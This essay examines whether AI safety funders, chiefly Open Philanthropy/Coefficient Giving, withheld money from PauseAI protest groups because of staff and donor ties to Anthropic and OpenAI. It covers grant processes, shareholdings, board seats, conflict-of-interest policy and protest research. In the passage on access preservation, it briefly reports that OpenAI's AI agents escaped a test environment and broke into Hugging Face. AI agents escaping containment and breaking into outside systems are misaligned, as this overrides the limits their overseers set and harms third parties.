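# Conflicts of interest and AI safety funders' reluctance to back protest against AI companies

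## The funders, the companies and the protest groups

Since 2023, groups that protest against advanced AI development have accused the largest funder of AI safety (work meant to keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe) of refusing them money for the wrong reasons. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, asked the funder in 2023 to support advocacy for a pause in AI development. It declined, and she blames its ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The funder's staff and defenders say it judged protest on its merits.

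The funders and the protesters come from the same small community. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of the field's growth to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and Elmore spent a decade as an organiser in it. The largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had put $330 million into the field by 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, both thought that safety research should happen close to the industry and on its best models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people in the same community decided that the companies needed a counterweight and turned to public activism. The split stems from a disagreement about the frontier companies, those that build the most capable models, here mainly Anthropic and OpenAI.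 One camp thinks these companies take the risks more seriously than rivals such as Meta do, while the other thinks they have done more than anyone to speed up the race.

### The funders

The largest funder has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but Good Ventures still pays for most of its work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving across all causes in 2025, including a little over $200 million from other donors.

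Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best recent count of AI safety funding. Manifund, a platform for making grants publicly, last updated it on 1 November. The shares below are calculated from its 2025 totals.

| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety grants in 2025 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures | $409 million | 72% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | 6% |
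| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin | $7 million | 1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Many smaller donors | $1.2 million | 0.2% |

These numbers are rough because some money is counted twice, where one funder on the list gives to another, and because Coefficient counts its own giving differently. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training in 2025, which would bring its share down to about 69%. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but other funders are growing too, and Manifund's forecasts put Coefficient's share for that year at a little over half. The biggest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, at an estimated $250 million, and it is unlikely to fund protests against OpenAI.

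The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best-known alternative to Coefficient. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, set his own priorities for it, which include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of the fund's giving at 86%. The fund is less separate from Coefficient than it used to be, because Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Coefficient, joined as a second donor in 2026. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round.

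The Future of Life Institute gives away much less, and it campaigns as well as making grants. In March 2023 it published the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Long-Term Future Fund was where individuals with small, unusual projects applied. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, then shrank, and closed in August 2026. A new Transformative AI Fund took over part of its work. *Closing the LTFF*, the departing managers' account, gives a reason for caution about funding advocacy that is unrelated to AI companies. Grants close to policy and advocacy were among those that caused the most legal work and reputational risk for the charity that housed the fund, and one manager noticed that he was gradually considering a narrower range of grants.

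### How a recommendation becomes a grant

Coefficient advises and Good Ventures pays, though the two are less separate than that suggests. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of its staff work at two entities that make no grants. A staff member, called the grant investigator, takes up a proposal or looks for a group worth funding. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one other person. Staff then send a recommendation to the body that will pay, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund or a donor-advised fund (an account at an outside charity, which pays out on the donor's advice). That body runs its legal checks and transfers the money.

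Those last steps almost never stop a grant. Over 99% of recommended grants have gone through, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. When a group gets nothing, it is therefore nearly always because the staff did not recommend a grant, and that is the stage at which to look for the influence of a tie to Anthropic. The 99% figure does not make the staff independent of the donors, because staff who know what a donor will not pay for have no reason to recommend it. Tuna chairs the boards of both staff entities and Moskovitz sits on both. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organisation as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures.

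In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient publicly urged other philanthropists to back groups that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support". Some of those donors make their own decisions about grants. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who reviews its AI safety recommendations one at a time. When Coefficient turns down a proposal, outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff thought little of it, liked it but knew Good Ventures would not fund it, or offered it to another donor who declined.

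Under US tax law, private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, and pause groups lobby. But Coefficient could pay for such work through the Action Fund, which is a social welfare organisation and may lobby freely.

### The protest groups

PauseAI and PauseAI US campaign for the same cause but have separate leaders, staff and funding. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a chat server for volunteers. It now has national groups in more than fifteen countries and a chief executive, Maxime Fournes. It demands a binding international treaty to halt work on the most advanced general-purpose AI systems until someone knows how to keep them under control. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people in London, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta.

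Its leaders see protest as a way to show how many people want action on AI risk. They say politicians already hear good arguments from policy experts but do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. They cite a member of the European Parliament who told them she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act.

Elmore's PauseAI US holds demonstrations and lobbies Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), a notice of a grant to the group, gives its message as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe."

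PauseAI and PauseAI US are both tiny. PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total over its first three years, and PauseAI US has put its yearly budget at about $440,000, with three staff. Coefficient's AI grants for 2025 alone come to more than 600 times what PauseAI had spent since it was founded, so cost does not explain why funders held back.

Elmore expelled the founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. The group demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, where police arrested several of them. Unlike a lawful march, a blockade keeps people out of a building, and participants usually expect arrest and hope the trial will bring publicity.

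The US tax authority ruled in 1975 that a peace group could not have tax-exempt status when its main activity was sponsoring protests at which it urged people to break local laws. That ruling is enough to explain why a charitable foundation would turn Stop AI away. But the refusals to fund PauseAI and PauseAI US are worth arguing about, and critics who treat all three groups alike make the funders' position easier to defend than it should be.

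### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) requires only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence. American lawyers use much the same idea. A lawyer has a conflict when there is a significant risk that her own interests will limit what she does for a client, and a federal judge must recuse himself wherever someone could reasonably question his impartiality, even if he would have ruled fairly.

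All of these definitions describe a situation. They deliberately leave motives open, since outsiders can seldom discover a person's motives and the person may not know them either. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest from the day she buys them, even when she prescribes a competitor's drug. In grantmaking, the primary interest is reducing AI risk as far as the money allows, and a secondary interest might be a shareholding, a spouse's job or a friendship. Showing that such ties exist is enough to show a conflict of interest. Elmore also claims that the ties decided the outcome, which needs separate evidence.

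Conflicts also vary in severity. The Institute of Medicine's report considers the value of the secondary interest, the closeness of the relationship, how much discretion the person has, and who can hold them accountable. The last two factors make conflicts in philanthropy more serious, because a grantmaker can reject an application for any reason or none and doesn't have to explain the decision, and the applicant cannot appeal.

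### Why a funder might say no

Most refusals have ordinary reasons. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post that Coefficient staff published in May 2026, lists reasons why even a group they admire can go underfunded: its next project may fall below the bar for impact per dollar, or staff may not have time to assess it. Staff time is the limiting resource, and a $300,000 protest group may take as long to investigate as a $30 million laboratory. These reasons might explain a single refusal, but they don't explain as well why a funder would, allegedly, shut out a whole kind of work for years. There are three main candidate explanations for that.

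Private gain is the crudest conflict of interest. Someone with a say in a funding decision, or someone close to them, holds shares or a job that would lose value if the protesters won the pause they want. The person may not be acting in bad faith, since people find it easy to doubt a plan that would cost them money.

Access preservation means avoiding confrontation to keep influence, information or working relations at a company. Elmore thinks it explains most of the hostility she has met. She says effective altruists take it for granted that AI safety means staying on good terms with the companies.

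The remaining possible explanation for the funders' reluctance is strategic judgment, meaning that they sincerely think other work reduces AI risk more for the same money. Protest might be useless or harmful.

A funder's wish to keep its access to AI companies can be self-serving, as when a grantmaker hopes to work at one someday, and critics tend to class it with private gain. But someone who cares only about safety could want access just as much. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI called in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit to which Coefficient had granted about $36.6 million the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for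 six days. OpenAI might have allowed this even if Redwood's main funder were also paying for marches outside its offices, but a grantmaker could honestly fear otherwise and turn down PauseAI for that reason alone, with no money at stake. This honest fear leads to the same decision as the self-serving one, and the same person can easily have both.

The most common strategic argument against protest is that it backfires, because the public comes to link worry about AI with cranks, politicians keep their distance, and companies stop talking to moderates as well. Funders other than Coefficient share this worry. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers do not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The opposite claim is that radicals make moderates look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical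 flank effect. Research on other causes offers some support for both claims. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments and found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads or damaging property lowered support for the movement that used them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, found that a faction with radical tactics raised support for the moderate faction beside it. Outside the laboratory, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after climate protesters disrupted the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of the protesters also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, but their support for climate policy did not change. These findings are compatible, since disruptive protest can reduce support for the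 group that carries it out while increasing support for more moderate groups. The studies all concerned disruptive or more extreme tactics in causes other than AI. They provide some evidence against funding Stop AI but very little about the effects of a lawful march of 300 people through London, so a funder considering such a march has to rely mostly on its own judgment.

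## Ties between the funders and Anthropic and OpenAI

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares for the grant, according to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017).

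Open Philanthropy wanted a relationship with OpenAI more than the research its money would fund. When OpenAI asked about funding for safety work, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. It also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make safety a more respectable subject.

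Open Philanthropy was seeking access to a frontier company in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. A funder that preferred working with the companies then, when it had no financial stake in them, might well have turned down protesters in 2023 for the same reason.

At the end of its write-up of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for such a partnership, largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not name the advisers it had relied on, but Amodei and Christiano may have been among them. The judgment that OpenAI would matter a great deal was right, but a funder would normally want to hear it from people who did not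 work for the applicant.

Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that part of the grant "was getting a board seat". A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembers a more casual offer, in which OpenAI's Sam Altman invited a major backer to join in if it liked. On either account, Open Philanthropy got the board seat it wanted, though outsiders can't easily tell what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI.

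The public knows about the shared house and the engagement because Open Philanthropy used to publish such relationships alongside its grants. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, it stopped publishing these disclosures by default, and it has since kept most of them internal. It never published write-ups, and so never published disclosures, for applications it refused. Outsiders therefore cannot look up who had which ties when Open Philanthropy declined to fund Elmore.

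### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, and Open Philanthropy's closest ties to the industry shifted from OpenAI to Anthropic. The founders worried that OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

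Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these investments made the two donors part-owners of a frontier company. Tallinn guesses that the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. Moskovitz reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Some Anthropic employees later described this as a priority at the time but never a commitment. If Moskovitz did believe there was such a policy, he could have seen the investment as a contribution to safety as well as a way to make money.

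Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a third investor with links to effective altruism, later paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers, ending the tie in 2024.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, was also on Anthropic's board until 2024. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* confirms that Muehlhauser stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Just before that announcement, the board's other three members were Dario Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and Daniela Amodei, who was married to Open Philanthropy's co-founder.

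Muehlhauser's board seat is the tie most relevant to protest. As a director, he had legal duties to the company in 2023, when Elmore asked for money. At the time, he also ran the programme closest to her kind of work. He attributed his resignation from the board to a conflict between the seat and Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. These facts do not show that he handled Elmore's request or that the seat affected the answer.

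Some people who follow AI safety thought he should have kept his seat on Anthropic's board instead of his job at Open Philanthropy. They argued that Open Philanthropy could have found another grantmaker with similar views, whereas a safety-minded director of Anthropic was hard to replace. One of them also doubted that the conflict was serious, because the few applied policy projects that Open Philanthropy funded were mostly ones that Anthropic supported. This is weak reassurance, because a conflict that influenced grantmaking would also be likely to result in few grants that Anthropic disliked.

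Anthropic's executives drew on the same circle for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* lists the first five trustees, including Christiano, the former housemate and adviser, Neil Buddy Shah, who had worked at GiveWell, and Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, was also a trustee, and Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at his discretion. These links are looser than a board seat and mostly reflect how few people had thought hard about AI risk before 2023 and how well they knew one another.

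Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He gave his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as one reason in Karnofsky (2024), *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. Moskovitz replied by thanking Amodei "for luring him to San Francisco", where Karnofsky had first met Moskovitz and his wife about fourteen years earlier. He added that other advisers would probably never have mentioned AI to them. Amodei thus helped start the relationship from which Open Philanthropy grew, years before Anthropic was founded.

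Nine months after he went to Carnegie, Karnofsky joined Anthropic. The company did not announce the hire, but confirmed it after Mathews and Goldman noticed the change on his LinkedIn profile. Karnofsky reports to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for the precautions that more powerful models require.

Others have also moved from funders to Anthropic and OpenAI. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research on how soon transformative AI might come and how dangerous it might be, left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith (2025) mentions in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he showed the announcement to both organisations' communications staff before he published it. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work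 on AI for preventing and treating disease.

Job moves are common in small fields, and Carlsmith's former job was in research rather than grantmaking. Even so, these moves show that a grantmaker could realistically hope to work at Anthropic someday, and that hope would not appear in a register of investments.

### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave the largest of these interests a public market price. Each of the seven co-founders, including Daniela Amodei, holds between 237 million and 241 million shares. At the next day's price of about $85, each holding was worth roughly $20 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, a little over 1% of their stake.

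All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. If Daniela Amodei keeps hers, she will still have around $4 billion. On these figures, a pause that cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth would cost Karnofsky's household about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million if she had already given away the pledged shares.

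Those sums are a poor guide to what anyone had at stake in 2023, because most of the increase is recent. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in January 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each founder then held about 1.8%, which works out at $6.8 billion. By October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, put the figure at double that. The founders' stakes were already large by ordinary standards at the start of 2025, and people who expected AI to transform the economy had more reason than most to expect the shares to rise sharply. But a critic who links a $20 billion fortune to a refusal from 2023 is using a figure from three years later.

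Moskovitz's Anthropic holding is harder to estimate. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024 but does not show how much of this, if any, was Anthropic stock.

Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's value at around $1.1 trillion on the day after the listing. A 0.1% stake would be worth $1.1 billion, equal to 14% of everything Good Ventures owned in mid-2024 and nearly three times what it paid out in the preceding year. A 0.7% stake would be worth about as much as the entire foundation was in mid-2024. A first-round investor could plausibly own a stake in that range, even after dilution in later rounds. Anthropic could therefore have gone from a minor investment to a major part of the couple's philanthropic wealth in under two years, without anyone buying another share.

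Good Ventures' third director, alongside Tuna and Moskovitz, is Divesh Makan, a founder of the investment firm Iconiq. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and has a stake worth over $26 billion. This link probably did not affect protest funding, because Iconiq began investing two years after Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down, and Good Ventures accepts nearly everything the staff recommend.

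### The safeguards

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* summarizes the funder's written policy, using the same text it published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The policy covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. Grant investigators must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grantmaking, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team consults the leadership, decides which conflicts matter and sets a remedy for each. The investigator may only have to tell the other approvers, or may have to bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Staff cannot trade shares in companies on an internal restricted list.

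These sensible rules make it hard for an investigator to send money quietly to a spouse's employer, but they fit this dispute less well. The policy's examples are nearly all about favouritism, such as an investigator who assesses a grant to a friend, or a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Elmore's complaint is about the reverse case, in which a grantmaker's spouse works at a company whose main business the applicant wants to shut down. The duty to disclose "financial interests" could, on a careful reading, cover this case, but an investigator with no connection to PauseAI US might not think of it.

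Another weakness is that investigators don't have to tell their managers about a conflict until an investigation or renewal begins. A grantmaker who looks at a protest group's proposal for ten minutes and decides not to investigate never has to disclose one. Most applicants to any large funder are rejected this way, and a conflicted person can do the most harm at this stage with the least scrutiny.

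The policy applies to "team members", and its public summary has no rule about what the donors own, so Moskovitz could hold any amount of Anthropic stock without violating the policy. Outsiders cannot check whether the system works because the disclosure lists and remedies are confidential.

Recusal, the strongest remedy in the policy, works best when only one person has a conflict. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's co-founder was married to Anthropic's president, the head of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking was an Anthropic director, and Open Philanthropy's main donor was an Anthropic investor. If all three had recused themselves from every decision about groups that campaign against Anthropic, those decisions would have passed to more junior staff, who worked under at least one of them and needed another to fund their recommendations. The staff would have known their bosses' views on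 the frontier companies without being told. Only someone outside the organisation, with their own money to commit, could have decided free of these ties.

Some organisations in the field avoid conflicts of interest instead of managing them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down donations to stay impartial and to be seen as impartial. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient.) METR's rule would be difficult for a foundation to copy. Coefficient, for example, exists to give away one couple's fortune, so it can hardly refuse their money.

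Karnofsky's departure did more than the policy could. He explained that he had spent about a year on AI safety standards and no longer did much grantmaking, but that people were confused about his role because he had once overseen grantmaking. Leaving ended that confusion, and applicants who had offended Anthropic no longer had to wonder whether the husband of Anthropic's president would see their proposals at work.

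But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. He had spent years shaping its view of AI, including its belief that safety work should happen close to the best models, and he had a good deal of influence on its choice of senior staff. His departure also came too late to affect the 2023 refusal. However, his account of his last year suggests that he was already somewhat removed from grantmaking when Elmore applied, which weakens the simplest version of her charge, that he himself protected his wife's company.

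One reader of Karnofsky's announcement guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause, and asked whether he would do anything about it, such as selling equity. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of her equity and that the decision was hers. He added that the shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating them could affect who governed Anthropic. He also doubted that a sale would do much to reduce his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company that his wife ran, "equity or no".

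His last point is right, because selling the shares would not remove the conflict created by his marriage. He was unusually frank in saying that his conflict of interest was significant and was not going away. But the point is a weaker reason to keep the shares, since he could still reduce his financial conflict, which is enormous at today's prices. He also has an interest in OpenAI through his wife, who used to work there, and shares in OpenAI would give her no say in how Anthropic is governed.

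The voting argument has been somewhat weaker since the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a new arrangement in which a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share, with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. If a founder can sell her ordinary shares and keep her part in the special one, she can give up most of the money without giving up control. She would still lose some influence, since ordinary shares carry the other 49.9% of the vote.

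As further reassurance, Karnofsky has said publicly that he would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's equity, if it affected it at all, and he pointed out that his job at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants. When he moved to Anthropic in 2025, he stayed out of grantmaking, but his personal interest became more direct because the company now employs him as well as his wife.

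Moskovitz addressed his own conflict of interest by moving his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. This is a real sacrifice, because he cannot take the money back and no longer gets richer when Anthropic's price rises. Private gain was never the most convincing explanation of his motives, since he and his wife are giving away their fortune and have little need for a slightly larger one. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) puts that fortune at $20 billion and their giving so far at more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in 2025.

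The transfer still leaves the charitable budget exposed. If the vehicle keeps the shares, the funding for every cause it supports will rise and fall with Anthropic's value. The people who run it might come to see a pause as a threat to malaria nets and farm animal welfare. They would feel no guilt about this bias, because none of the money is theirs, so it could last longer than one based on greed. TNW makes the related point that if AI shares fall, the field's budget for scrutinising AI companies shrinks just when the case for scrutiny gets stronger.

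The donors could mostly solve this by selling their shares and buying a broad mix of investments, now that the listing has created a public market for the shares. Selling would not undo any habits of mind they picked up as investors, but it would remove the financial reason for them.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, denies that his organisation belongs to one side. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. This is accurate about Coefficient's past funding, since Facebook stock paid for most of the $7 billion it has given away. It is less convincing about future funding, since Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be a main channel for their giving.

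### Tallinn and Wei Dai on owning Anthropic

Tallinn has defended his shareholding in more detail than any other funder. He did so in the comments on an online essay which argued that Anthropic's founders and early backers had sped up the race they claimed to fear. There he addressed a question he is often asked, which is why he invests in AI if he is worried about it.

He described his policy as, roughly, to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had in practice followed similar policies. In its defence, he argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found venture capital without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He also said that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares would do best.

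The last of these is a form of hedging, as when a farmer who fears drought buys shares in an irrigation company. The argument is good but limited, and it is weakest on whether investors like Tallinn helped Anthropic get started. He thought it plausible, though he was not sure, that the company had used the names of safety-minded investors to recruit its first staff. At the time, he had worried about seeming to endorse the company and had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic researchers in the field. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

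Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and for work on decision theory, had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn suggested that functional decision theory might favour Dai's choice. On that theory, a person should choose as if also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way, so investors cannot all justify investing by saying that the money would otherwise have come from someone else. Dai replied that he put little weight on the theory here because he doubted that humans reason alike closely enough for it to apply. He had declined mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. Another important reason was that owning the shares might bias what he thought and said in the company's favour.

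Tallinn's three points are about whether his money speeds up AI and how much safety work it later pays for. They do not address Dai's worry about how the shares would affect their owner. Over some years, an investor could become more willing to believe Anthropic's account of itself, and have trouble noticing the change, even if he was right that his stake made no difference to the company.

Hedging also makes a funder's income depend on the thing he is trying to restrain. Tallinn wants speed limits on AI, and an effective one would probably reduce the value of his AI shares and so his future giving. His giving has depended on market prices before. When someone asked why his published giving had fallen short, he blamed cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of turning assets into cash. He added that the public page listing his grants left out about half of his philanthropy.

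Tallinn has the same kind of financial conflict that Moskovitz had before the transfer, without a marriage like Karnofsky's or a board seat like Muehlhauser's. If owning shares in Anthropic were enough to turn a funder against protest, Tallinn should be reluctant to fund it.

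## The case that these ties kept money from protest

### Elmore's account

In early 2023, Elmore was studying wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research group whose main client was Open Philanthropy. Then the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause, and polls convinced her that most American adults would support one. She saw a huge opportunity for AI safety that nobody was using, so she left her job to campaign for a halt.

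Her fullest account of what came next is in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, titled *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She knew from her old job that the way to approach Open Philanthropy was to start by talking to staff about a new "cause area", a problem the funder might decide to work on. She had done this before for other people. This time, she says, the staff were "very cagey" and gave her "nonsensical answers" about why they couldn't pursue it. This seemed odd to her because Open Philanthropy often paid for quick studies of possible causes, including some she found bizarre.

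In this account, Elmore was gauging the staff's interest, and they declined to look into pause advocacy. She does not describe a formal application with a budget. Neither side has published the reasons the staff gave her, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were false, merely weak, or a polite cover for doubts about her plan.

Elmore did not publicly blame Anthropic at first. In July 2023 she asked for $85,000 on Manifund to spend six months organising a popular movement for a moratorium. She wrote in the thread that people in AI safety "were biased against political advocacy" (Elmore, 2023). She had noticed something similar in animal welfare, where people underestimated how much loud activist groups had helped quiet campaigns win larger cages from food companies. If the same bias existed in animal welfare, where nobody was protecting shares in Anthropic, it alone could have led Open Philanthropy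 to reject her proposal.

By the end of 2025 her explanation was much harsher. She wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that Open Philanthropy had turned her down "because they serve Anthropic's interests" and that the staff "just lied to me".

She told Shapira she had reached this view after noticing that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety had gone towards recruiting and training people, and that the good jobs for those people were at OpenAI and Anthropic. She said she had also learned that Open Philanthropy staff privately called Anthropic "our player". That would be damaging if true, but she did not hear it herself and did not say who told her.

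Her memory of the amounts is unreliable. She recalled that Moskovitz gave $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic, several times the total from all the investors in its first round. She may have confused his investment with FTX's. The error doesn't change what the staff told her in 2023, but it is a reason for some caution about a story reconstructed three years later.

The inference is reasonable up to a point, because intelligent people who give bad reasons for a decision often have another reason they would rather not mention. But that reason need not be ties to Anthropic. Staff who doubted that Elmore could run an organisation, or who found protest embarrassing, would also have had trouble telling her so.

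### How the ties could work without anyone lying

The accusation is more convincing without the claim that anyone lied. Elmore and her allies describe several pressures that could have kept money from protest even if everyone at Open Philanthropy had been honest.

A pause would cost Anthropic's shareholders money, because investors who value the company at over $1 trillion are paying largely for products that do not exist yet. The loss might be limited, since Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and would save the expense of training new ones. Elmore told Shapira, who owns shares in Google and expects to profit from AI before it goes wrong, that it was "morally corrupting to be invested in the bad future in some way".

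Some people on the other side accept that financial ties can influence judgment. Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy researcher who left for Anthropic, took equity there and acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or absorb a fall in its share price. One reader asked why he was taking equity at all, when his job might lead him to conclude that further training of Claude was unsafe.

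Friendship could matter as much as money. Senior staff at Open Philanthropy had lived with or married some of the people a protest outside Anthropic would target. The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. In that world, he suggested, Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. A grantmaker in such a community would find it unpleasant to fund a demonstration against her friends, and would probably find the case for it weaker than a stranger would. She would be acting in good faith, out of loyalty to people she had good reason to trust.

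Career prospects are another possible conflict of interest. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to Elmore's forum post, argued that "People respond to incentives", effective altruists included. He wrote that people whose chance of a large salary at Anthropic depends on not making a fuss will be tempted to ignore or denounce PauseAI. Money is not the only incentive. Elmore thinks Carlsmith joined because helping to make Claude was too exciting to miss, and she replied "Sellout" when he announced the move. The interviewer in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* had read Carlsmith's long, anguished explanation and felt he deserved some understanding, but began to wonder after Elmore's reply whether this was too forgiving.

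The career argument assumes that grantmakers think about their future jobs, which can influence them without any deliberate scheming. Someone who might want to work at Anthropic in three years can simply feel no enthusiasm for a group that calls working there evil. The argument is weaker for 2023 than for later years, because Anthropic was then much smaller and a job there was worth much less.

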